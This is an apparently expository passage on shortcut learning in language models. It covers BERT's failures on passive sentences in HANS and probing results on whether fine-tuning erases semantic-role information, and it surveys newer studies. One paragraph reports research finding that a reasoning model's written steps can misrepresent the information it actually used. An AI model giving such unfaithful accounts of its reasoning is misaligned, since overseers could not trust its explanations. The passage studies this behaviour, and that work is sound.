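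The results on passive sentences are evidence against the idea that BERT had begun to use semantic roles. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't entail "The senators helped the managers", yet BERT accepted 87% of such pairs after the largest addition. It also began to reject a third of the valid inferences from passives, such as the one from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". Its average accuracy on the two kinds of inference fell from about 50% to 40%.

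Rejecting the hypothesis whenever a noun has moved to the other side of the verb is a simpler rule than "compare the roles", and it would explain much of this pattern. It gives the right answer for the swapped pairs and for the examples with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and "and", but the wrong answer for both kinds of passive. BERT can't have followed this rule strictly, since it still accepted two thirds of the valid passive inferences. But the added pairs contained only active sentences, so BERT could label them correctly without learning anything more.

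Min and colleagues suggest instead that pretraining left BERT with a weak representation of passives. Consistent with this, accuracy on the invalid passive inferences stayed at 1% after they added 1,215 pairs with passive sentences to the training data. However, the added pairs had an active premise and a passive hypothesis, while the order is reversed in HANS.

### Whether fine-tuning erases the information

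These results don't rule out that BERT fails on HANS because fine-tuning on MNLI erases the roles from its vectors. The added pairs might have worked by making the roles useful for the training task, so that fine-tuning preserved them. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tested for such losses by running the edge probes of Tenney and colleagues on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning tasks were MNLI, question answering on SQuAD, and parsing, which means working out the grammatical links between words. The table gives the F1 score before fine-tuning and how much it changed afterwards.

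| What the probe predicts | Before | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Lexical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity types | 96.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −6.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −13.6 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −5.8 |
| Proto-role properties | 84.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −6.6 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −20.7 |

Scores varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs, so the 0.4-point loss for roles after MNLI could be noise. Even after SQuAD, which caused the largest loss for roles, the probe scored more than 10 points above the lexical baseline. Complete erasure of role information is therefore not a plausible explanation for the HANS result.

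A more limited loss is still possible, because an edge probe can draw on every layer. It may find the roles in lower layers even if they have become harder to read from the top ones. Merchant and colleagues also compared the models without a probe. They measured how similar the vectors of 5,000 tokens were to one another in each model, then correlated these similarities before and after fine-tuning. After MNLI, most of the change was in the top layers, but the second-to-last layer still had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. A different probe, for sentence structure, found small losses, mainly in the last layer.

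The changes were also larger on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences. The edge probes used other datasets, mostly of single sentences, on which the fine-tuned BERT probably behaves more like the original. A fairer test would take a model that fails on HANS pairs and probe its top layer for roles in those pairs.

Merchant and colleagues also found that BERT did about as well on MNLI with only its lowest layers (three according to their text, six according to a figure caption), which suggests that deeper processing adds very little to the score. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that only BERT's later layers reflect a noun's role in the actual sentence. If those layers barely improve the MNLI score, training on MNLI would do little to connect them to the answer.

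Studies of other networks disagree on whether training erases the features a model doesn't use. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that networks favour the feature a classifier can most easily read from the untrained network, sometimes even when a harder feature predicts the label better. After training, classifiers could often still read the neglected feature, at least in part. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that image classifiers encoded the shortcut mainly in their early parts, and that the feature that should have decided the answer was lost mainly in the later parts. That would be compatible with BERT keeping the roles in its lower layers and losing some of them near the top.

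### Shortcuts in newer models

Text generators are usually trained with reinforcement learning as well as on labelled examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) examined Lovering and colleagues' question for reinforcement learning and found that this training favours features that are easier to extract.

More recent studies have found shortcuts in different kinds of systems. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos, and compared their accuracy with and without the video. On one test, fine-tuning widened the gap, so the model got more from the video even though it had also learned a shortcut. On another, accuracy with the video stayed the same while accuracy from the text alone rose by 17.0 points, so the shortcut had replaced part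 of what the model used to take from the video. The shortcut formed even though the researchers had filtered the training data to remove questions that a model could answer without watching.

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models to write out the steps of artificial arithmetic problems, some of which contained a number that gave away part of the solution. The models relied more on skipping steps in those problems. When an easier cue is available, a reasoning model's written steps may therefore be a poor guide to the information it used.

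It is not clear whether training more of a model's weights makes it more or less likely to rely on shortcuts. *Belief-Sim* (2026) trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to simulate how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation, then removed a shortcut cue and counted how many predictions changed. On one dataset, a fully fine-tuned Qwen changed 11% of its predictions, while a Qwen with only its output layer trained changed none. Ghaddar and colleagues had found the opposite with misleading names. Their fine-tuned BERT did far better than a separate network trained on BERT's frozen vectors. Both results may be right, since the two studies tested different cues and used different networks on top of the pretrained models.

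Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on which other feature it is compared with. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut relative to another feature, by how a model performs when the two conflict. Entity type was the feature the model should have used in the toy system, but it can be the shortcut in question answering. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) lists, among known shortcuts, assuming that the answer contains the first entity of the type the question asks for. Given "It was John whom Mary pushed" and the question "Who pushed somebody?", a system that relies on this shortcut would correctly recognise John as a person, use that information, and wrongly answer "John".
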